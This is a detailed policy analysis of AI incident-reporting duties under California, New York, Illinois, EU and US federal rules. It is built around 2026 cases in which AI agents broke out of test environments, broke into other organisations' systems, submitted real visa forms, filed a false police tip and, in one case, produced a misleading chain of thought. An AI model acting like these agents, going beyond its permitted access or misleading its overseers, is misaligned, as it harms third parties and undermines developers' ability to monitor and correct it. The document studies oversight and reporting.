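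The bill then became much weaker. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis from September of that year, explains that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns:

| Provision | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require harm | Those categories require actual harm |
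| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Disclosed to the public | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |

The harm requirement was therefore a deliberate concession. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

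The change to whistleblower protection also affects what the state can learn about incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The law's special protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees in California still have general protection if they report a violation of the law, but an agent incident the company did not have to report may not be a violation. An engineer at a contractor who noticed an open internet connection would have no special protection under SB 53.

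There is a reasonable case for light reporting requirements. The legislature wanted to avoid imposing costs on smaller companies behind the frontier, and it recognised that a report that became public could threaten public safety or hinder the response. Reports also take time to write and read, and a state office that received thousands of trivial ones might miss an important one.

The legislature kept the burden low by limiting reporting to extreme events and asking for only a few sentences about each. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports this short take so little work that the law could cover a much wider range of events. A narrow definition makes more sense for reports that require weeks of work. Their argument is persuasive, particularly because a death or a billion dollars in damage would usually reach the news without a reporting law.

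Wiener's opinion has shifted. In February 2026 he said it was too early to judge SB 53 and predicted that audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In July, days after OpenAI's announcement, he told KQED that the law was still strong, though he did not consider the work finished. In September he told Mission Local that critics who had called his warnings science fiction "were wrong", and that SB 1047 would have covered the breach.

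Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had reason to defend his first bill. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local, more modestly, that SB 1047 would have advanced the state's AI policy by about two years. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who represent California in Congress, told the site they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna said federal regulation would be better.

Newsom's office answers criticism of the veto by pointing to SB 53, which a spokesperson said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly right, because the law requires regular review of some definitions but not of what counts as a critical safety incident, and so must be reported. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large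 frontier developer, which determine who must report. Cal OES can't lower the reporting threshold through regulations either, because SB 53 only lets it accept equivalent federal rules in place of California's, so the legislature would have to amend the law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide that METR published for staff at AI companies, identifies two main differences from SB 53. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and their safety frameworks must be more detailed.

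The RAISE Act's shorter deadline would have made no difference in the Hugging Face breach, even if the act had been in force. According to Arnold and Llerena, all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so an event not reportable in California is not reportable in New York either. OpenAI also announced its role one day after it discovered the connection, well within both states' deadlines.

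The deadline could matter more in a case like the Medicare breach. If the breach had qualified for reporting, New York's deadline would have fallen about 12 days before California's, and both would have passed at least two weeks before OpenAI told Australia. But the breach caused no injury, and nothing published about it suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. Even a mandatory report would have gone to an American state, and SB 53 would not have required California to warn Australia.

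Illinois went further than California on audits. Its law, SB 315, is the first in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research depended on an invitation from the developer, a gap the law could fill by giving auditors a legal mandate. Periodic audits are unlikely to catch a break-in in progress, but auditors with access to a company's internal records could find that it had ignored earlier warnings.

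Arnold and Llerena also criticise some state laws, apparently including Illinois's, for restricting what officials may do with companies' assessments of risk from internal use. Those assessments may contain early signs of a threat to national security, which a state agency has neither the expertise nor the authority to handle, and nobody else can act on them if the agency can't share them. The federal government could also override the state laws altogether, and SB 53 explicitly does not apply where it conflicts with federal law.

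Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the three laws, do not expect legislation to be enough. In early September, they asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, which third parties would verify. They wrote that progress in AI was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action".

### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

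On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's two requests. OpenAI wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants the law to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models cannot get around a developer's internal controls.

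Several news outlets presented this as a reversal. Engadget writes that OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, but the bill its leaders opposed that year was SB 1047. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* notes that OpenAI's letter to Newsom in August 2025 warned about the cost of conflicting state rules without naming SB 53. The article describes this as a change of emphasis, which is more accurate, though OpenAI was certainly keener on state regulation after the breach than before it.

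The first request would address a weakness in SB 53, whose deadlines run from discovery but which does nothing directly to make developers discover incidents sooner. Compulsory monitoring could considerably shorten delays like those before OpenAI found the Medicare breach and Anthropic found its break-ins. The word "could" is also useful because it would cover near misses as well as successful break-ins.

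But the wording covers only incidents in which an agent threatens both an organisation's security controls and its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies, and so do Anthropic's break-ins. The thousands of messages on the German wiki probably do not, because anyone could read and edit the wiki. The false tip to the Philadelphia police does not qualify either, since Claude filled in a public form.

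The larger limitation is that OpenAI's published request asks for a duty to monitor but does not mention a duty to report what the monitoring finds. Unless the legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect a break-in by its agent within minutes, stop it, and still have no obligation under SB 53 to tell Cal OES or the company whose systems the agent had entered.

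## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already required incident reports when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI filed one, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act covers more kinds of harm than the American state laws and allows much larger fines. But lawyers disagree about whether it applies to a model that its developer is still testing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also admits that it learned of some agent incidents from the press.

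### Two reporting duties

The Act sets separate reporting duties for AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained program, and a system is something built on it, such as a chatbot or an agent.

Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission has published a template for them and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

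Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These are systems intended for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, border control or running critical infrastructure, or used as safety components in regulated products. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. A deployer that notices a serious incident must tell the provider first, and then the authorities.

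| | Article 55(1)(c) | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
| To whom | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, which must immediately tell the Commission |
| Deadline in the Act | "Without undue delay" | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
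| Status in early December 2026 | In force since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Postponed in practice until 2 December 2027 at the earliest |

The postponement comes from the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 covers no systems until the rules on which systems are high-risk take effect. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 55.

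Few of 2026's agent incidents would have come under Article 73 even without the delay. The Commission's draft guidelines, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, classify a system as high-risk based on its provider's intended use. A coding agent that broke into a hospital's computers would not become high-risk, because its provider did not intend it for hospital use. Article 55 contains the relevant duty for incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

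### The definition of a serious incident

Both duties use the definition in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
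- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is much wider than California's definition of a critical safety incident. It does not require a billion dollars in property damage or proof that a model has raised the risk of a catastrophe. The third category could be especially broad. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so an agent that copied people's private records might well cause a serious incident without injuring anyone or damaging anything.

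Like most of California's definition, this one still requires harm that has already happened, so it leaves out near misses. If an agent entered a power company's control network, looked around and left, its developer would probably have nothing to report. "Serious" is also hard to apply, because the Act does not define it. DLA Piper notes broad industry criticism that vague terms make it hard for companies to build a reporting process.

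### What the Code of Practice adds

"Without undue delay" does not tell a company how many days it has. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and which appeared in July 2025, is more specific. Commitment 9 in its chapter on safety and security sets a deadline for each type of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
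|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

Each deadline starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days.

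The first report must contain, as far as the developer knows:

- when the incident started and ended;
- what harm it did, and to whom;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- which model was involved;
- what evidence there is of the model's involvement;
- what the developer has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

Later reports add a root cause analysis, which covers the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. They also include related patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as data on near misses. Under the Code, the AI Office therefore receives information on near misses only as background to an incident that caused harm.

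Reporting in stages suits agent incidents. Under the Code, Anthropic could have reported its break-ins at once and explained them in a later update, instead of giving an explanation that it had to correct in September.

The Code also asks developers to look for incidents, such as in media reports and research papers, and to make it easy for users and other outsiders to report them. SB 53 has no equivalent. But the Code's deadlines start only when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so they do not shorten the time it takes to detect one. In the Medicare case, a five-day deadline would have expired around 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI told Australia but about two months after the breach.

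Only companies that sign the Code take on its commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 9.

A company that has signed the Code can rely on it to show that it complies with Article 55, while other companies must show this some other way. The Code is not law, even for signatories, so the Commission can fine a company for violating the Act but not for violating the Code. This limit may make little practical difference to signatories, because a company that missed a five-day deadline it had agreed to would struggle to argue that it had reported without undue delay.

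### Whether the Act covers a break-in during a test

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that developers may not have to report future incidents. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Bas Hennis (2026), who writes for a firm that sells training on the Act, doubts that OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face break-in. They disagree about the harm, the status of the Commission's guidance, and whether the Act applies to a model that nobody can buy.

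Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and no critical infrastructure stopped working, so only the criteria on property and fundamental rights could apply. On a narrow reading, the company lost some staff time and had to rebuild some machines, which is not serious harm to property. On a broad reading, agents took over production servers, copied private code and used 14 people's credentials without their consent. That could be serious harm to property, and it could also breach data protection law if the credentials or customer datasets contained personal data. The broad reading seems better for Hugging Face, but it works much less well for DseWiki, where the agents filled a public website with clutter that a moderator could delete.

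The Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, also from July 2025, support the broad reading. They include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model among the events that can be serious incidents, and give cyberattacks as an example. The Code's five-day deadline for such breaches is based on the same reading. If the guidance is right, the Hugging Face break-in was plainly reportable.

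Relying on the guidance presents two difficulties. First, a cybersecurity breach is not among the four harms in Article 3(49), and the Commission cannot add to a list that the EU's legislature enacted. The guidance can only be correct if such breaches usually lead to one of the four harms, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle that. Second, the guidance covers breaches related to a model or to the machines it runs on. This most naturally describes an attack on the developer, such as the theft of a model's weights, although an attack by the model on somebody else is also related to the model.

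So the guidance gives developers a strong reason to report, because it shows how the AI Office is likely to apply the Act, but it would be a weaker basis for a fine that a company challenged in court.

The dispute over unreleased models is harder to resolve. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think this puts testing out of the Act's reach. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, describes the Act as product legislation built around "placing on the market" and says experts have not agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model before its release. The Act's wording gives the lawyers' reading some support, since a company becomes the "provider" of a model by putting it on the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the research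 model behind most of the attack.

The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties for an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act's text also supports this reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That requirement would achieve very little if it began only at release.

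The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Elsewhere, the Act uses this phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it probably doesn't include an agent's accidental escape onto another company's servers, even though the agent is then in real-world conditions.

The exemption for work done before a model's release matters less in the Hugging Face case, because about 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. The exemption can hardly apply to a model that customers are using. The Medicare breach is a much better test of the narrow reading, because the agent ran only on an experimental model. If the narrow reading is right, a developer could avoid the duty by running its riskiest tests on models it did not plan to release.

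The Commission may not have to show that the break-ins were serious incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then ask whether the companies had properly considered what their models might do, which is a separate duty under Article 55.

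Whichever reading is correct, the AI Office's strongest remedies are poorly suited to these cases. It can restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled, but OpenAI's research model was never available to anyone and OpenAI stopped using it on 25 July. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that providers can say they have shut a model down and are using another. He suggests that regulators clarify what precautions they can demand, which might include limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

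### What the Commission heard, and from whom

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their break-ins before they told the public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On that account, OpenAI told the Commission no later than 21 July, one day after it connected its agents to Hugging Face, and would have met the Code's five-day deadline. Anthropic did so no later than 30 July, six days after it identified its three incidents, so it might have missed the deadline by a day, depending on when it spoke to the Commission.

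These conversations were informal, and neither company has published the date of a formal report. But the developers at least told the Commission about the break-ins promptly. The Commission did less well with two other incidents, which outside researchers uncovered.

The sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported DseWiki to the Commission. On 7 September, three days after the researchers published their study, journalists asked the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, about the wiki. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Commission was fully aware of the incident and had received an incident report from OpenAI. He would not say when it had arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki.

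Both can be true if Regnier was referring to the Hugging Face report, which the AI Office had at the time. He refused to give a date, so it is impossible to be sure. Euractiv's version is somewhat more likely, because it distinguishes between the two incidents and Regnier's words do not. Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the wiki case did not qualify as a serious incident anyway. That seems right on the published facts, since the harm was small and easy to undo.

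The other incident concerns RubyGems, a public registry of software written in the Ruby programming language. On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit anything. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

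Soares writes that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required, and Euractiv's headline implies the same. The spokesperson confirmed only that no report had been received. Euractiv's article says the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, and suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty quite narrowly.

If OpenAI's account is correct, the agents did no harm and there was no serious incident. If the researchers are correct, the agents attempted a break-in, but nothing published shows that they succeeded, so it would be a near miss. OpenAI can therefore make a good case that it did not have to report the RubyGems episode. That is also a good argument that the definition of a serious incident is too narrow, because a regulator would want to hear from the developer about an attempt to exploit a flaw in a registry that many programmers rely on.

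| Incident | How the Commission learned of it | Formal report from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From OpenAI, before the public did | Yes |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From Anthropic, before the public did | Apparently, but no date is public |
| DseWiki | Unclear | Sources conflict |
| RubyGems | Unclear, though independent researchers made it public | None by 18 September |

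The timing also limits what the Commission can do, because all four took place before 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. The duty to report had already applied for a year by then. The Commission could argue that the duty continues until a company fulfils it, which would make a report still missing in September a new violation. It has not said publicly whether it takes that view.

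In Lisbon on 9 November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but said the Commission still lacked an overall view, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said this was because the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing and the Commission has sometimes found out about incidents from the press.

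### From information requests to formal proceedings

Since August, the AI Office has asked AI companies for information in at least two rounds. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, these are formal requests under Article 91 of the Act. Each must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the company has to supply, and set a deadline. A company can be fined for ignoring a request or replying with false or misleading information. The Commission uses requests before deciding whether to open proceedings, in which it could establish a violation and impose a penalty, so a request is not itself an accusation.

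The first requests went out at the end of August, on the 29th according to Mondaq. One set, unrelated to agents, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other set, on safety, covered how companies secure their models, whether they let outside experts test them, and how they monitor them after release. According to Constantin, the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

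The Commission did not at first name the companies that received the safety questions. In an interview published on 9 October in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned several Chinese firms. The same day, the Commission convened its panel of independent scientists for a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, adds that the two companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

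The second round of questions dealt directly with the incidents. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent these questions to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday, 6 November. The office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, and which models were responsible. Bloomberg dates the questions about the break-ins to October, but Virkkunen's own date is better. It also fits KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, which counts two requests to each company and dates their replies to 24 November.

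The AI Office was asking these basic questions four months after the first break-in became public. It would already have had most of the answers if the reporting duty covered near misses and minor intrusions.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against the two companies in October, when several news outlets, including Euronews in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), wrote that the EU was already "investigating" them. The word was accurate in its everyday sense but misleading in its legal one. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported from unnamed sources that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January at the latest. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

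The largest possible fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that comes to:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

California's maximum penalty for the same company would be $1 million per violation, so the threat of an EU fine is much harder to ignore. But the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, and doing so would cause political problems. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

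The AI Office may also be short of money and staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them immediately. But a Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce its security safeguards.

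### Incidents that involve several agents

The Commission issued draft guidance on Article 73 on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes one faulty system, one event and a simple causal link between them. This problem will matter more once agents are common in high-risk uses.

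They give several examples of harm that does not fit this pattern. Pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market pushed prices up by reacting to one another, although nobody had told them to coordinate. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems responded to one another so quickly that almost a trillion dollars of market value disappeared within minutes. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that state-linked attackers had divided a cyberattack into small, innocent-looking tasks and had Claude carry them out one at a time. No single task would have looked like a reportable incident.

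The diagnosis is convincing, but the examples are weaker evidence about Article 73 than they appear. The Act does not list fuel pricing or share trading as high-risk uses, so better guidance would not make such events reportable under that article. Claude is a general-purpose model, so the attack Anthropic described falls under Article 55.

The difficulty is clearer in a case that Article 73 would cover. Suppose that one company's agent manages demand on an electricity grid and another company's agent manages supply. Each agent responds reasonably to the other, but together they cause a blackout. Each provider checks its own logs, finds no malfunction, concludes that the other system is to blame, and files no report. Yet the Act's definition includes harm that a system "indirectly" leads to, so both providers may have to report. The guidance could state this in a sentence and tell providers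 to report when they suspect an interaction they cannot see in full.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want the guidance to cover harm that builds up over many small events, and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report. The case for such a reporting route has since grown stronger, because outside researchers brought both DseWiki and RubyGems to light and had no formal route to a regulator under the draft.

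They expected the guidance to become legally binding in August 2026. Such guidance is not binding, and the Omnibus has since postponed the rules that the guidance explains. At the end of May 2026, the European Commission's consultation page still offered only the draft. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version since, so it has not yet answered the criticism.

The draft guidelines on classification cover some cases in which several agents act together. According to Mondaq, they treat connected AI systems as a single system if their joint output serves a high-risk purpose, and they extend this to agents that coordinate linked actions. A company could not escape the rules by dividing a recruitment system into five agents, none of which makes the final decision. But the principle depends on somebody having designed the agents to work together, so it does not cover the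 two agents on the electricity grid, which belong to different companies and have no common purpose.

The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents and thousands of actions over several days, but one company ran all the agents and could describe the whole event in one report. In an attack by agents from different developers, each company would have only part of the record. The Commission has until December 2027 to decide which of those companies should report and what each should say about agents it does not control.

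## United States federal policy and bills

The United States has no federal law that requires AI developers to report agent incidents. In October 2026 the White House told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary advice on handling them. Two bills in the House of Representatives would create a legal duty to report, but they differ on whether the authorities could use a company's report against that company.

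### What companies already had to disclose

General laws cover some agent incidents. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces a rule that requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors, according to a survey of existing law that CNA published on 16 September. The company may make that decision long after the incident.

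The rule did not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic when their agents broke into other organisations, because neither was a public company. It may soon apply to Anthropic, which had filed for a stock market listing by late October, as Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Google and Meta are public, but a break-in that does little damage would rarely matter to investors in companies of their size.

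All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and federal law adds duties in sectors such as healthcare and finance. As in Australia, these duties fall on the organisation that suffers the breach, not on the developer whose agent caused it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its AI is. The Justice Department could also argue that a developer knowingly or recklessly allowed its agent to commit a crime. These powers let the government punish a company afterwards, but they do not require the company to report incidents.

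| Incident | Closest existing duty | Why it probably did not bind the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Data breach laws | Hugging Face held the data |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | Data breach laws | An outside organisation held the private information that the model viewed |
| False homicide tip | None | The tip exposed no data and had no effect on investors or consumers |
| Visa applications | None | The model used a public form and entered no protected system |
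| Messages on DseWiki | None | Anyone could read and edit the wiki |

An agent that escapes its test environment and stops before it reaches anyone's data would also fall outside all these laws.

### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its main commitments, including controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, and an outside auditor. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* also lists reviews by each company's board. Neither account mentions a promise to report incidents to the government.

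Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

The Force's demand came five days later, in response to Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications and the false homicide tip. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish article, relays the Force's statement from Axios. The Force said companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, repair the harm quickly and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. It called this a critical national security duty and warned that it would not tolerate delay.

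The statement seems to have no legal basis. Axios pointed out that it specified no penalty or means of enforcement. Trump's announcement also gave the Force no stated authority, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* that "we still do not know what authority this new role will have". A White House task force cannot impose a duty on companies by issuing a statement. A federal agency can impose one only under a power that Congress has given it, and it usually has to publish a draft rule for comment first.

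News reports disagree about whether AI companies must now report incidents because they use "require" in different senses. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* writes that the administration "has required" companies to report, which accurately describes what the Force told them, but it also notes that the mechanism and sanctions are unspecified. Clayton added to the confusion on 17 October when he said that the government was "requiring" laboratories to address any harms. MeriTalk reports that, in the same interview, he cited the visa applications as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting. The Force would have had less need to consider this if the demand of 9 October had been legally binding.

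Companies still have reasons to comply. Ferguson's agency can investigate them for deceiving consumers, and Trump said in September that the government would use the existing criminal and civil justice system to look for wrongdoing. A company that angers the Force may therefore attract the attention of agencies with enforcement powers. But being slow to tell the White House is not illegal, so those agencies would have to prove that the company had broken some other law.

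### The reporting system assigned to Emil Michael

The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. This started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The deadline is therefore 12 February 2027, though it would be 1 February if counted from Trump's announcement.

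Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead separate work on the accord. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, the Force's assignment is to examine existing ways of reporting AI incidents and improve the government's response under its existing powers. This fits with the meeting, which did not discuss new laws or rules.

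Kupor seemed to want more than voluntary reports. "We're not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work, he said on 12 October in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. Officials probably couldn't verify what a company told them without a legal right to see its records.

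At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. CNA's report, which relies on an administration spokesperson, gives no date for the standards and does not say whether they would be mandatory. The Force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. This would help victims report attacks, but it would not affect a developer's fear of prosecution over its own agent.

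### Advice for tests that go wrong

The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October are more detailed than anything the Force has said. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA singled out unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Agents of this kind carried out most of 2026's known break-ins.

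The agencies call an incident a cybersecurity incident when a computer system is the target, and a control incident when an AI system is the source of the trouble. A break-in by an agent can be both. An agent can also cause a control incident without hacking anything, and the examples in National Law Review include unauthorised messages to outsiders, unauthorised payments and the misuse of physical machinery. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look very much like a control incident. That is probably right, because the model's task was to fill in a practice form and it submitted the real one.

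The advice on preparation assumes that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings. Operators should give an agent only the access its task needs, let it reach only approved addresses, and route that traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also assess the risk before a test, and begin only if senior leaders accept that risk. Checking the permitted connections might have caught the open internet link in Anthropic's tests.

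For detection, the agencies recommend monitoring the model, the software that runs it, the host machine and the network. They also suggest planting "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something it should not be able to reach. An agent must not be able to alter the monitors or their logs. Network monitoring would have helped in Anthropic's PyPI case, where the model's chain of thought was misleading.

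If something goes wrong, the agencies advise operators to shut down the agent, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence, including any actions that the system blocked. OpenAI did not pause its test after the June warning. The agencies also advise having people verify the key facts and cross-checking them with models from a different family. METR's investigators did most of their reading without that cross-check, because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the attack. Before restarting, an operator should test whether its new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. If the incident happened during training, the repair must not teach the model to hide the behaviour.

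The reporting advice has three parts:

- tell the parties whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders;
- meet any legal duty to report, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses;
- inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible".

Voluntary reports to the agencies should describe the damage to a system and explain the agent's unsanctioned actions, which ordinary cybersecurity reports usually leave out. But "as early as feasible" sets no deadline, and OpenAI could have argued that it met that standard even in the Medicare case.

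Parnes objects that the agencies wrote for the laboratories and not for the organisations that the laboratories' agents harm. He counts about 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected outsiders. None of the victims he lists was training or testing an agent at the time. By his own tally the true total is more than 80, but he does not show how he reached that figure.

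His most useful point is that a victim notified late may already have deleted the records that would show what the agent did. He writes that companies typically keep logs for 90 days, while OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. He also notes that the agencies tell a laboratory to revoke only the credentials it controls, so the victim has to find and cancel any access the agent gained on the victim's systems.

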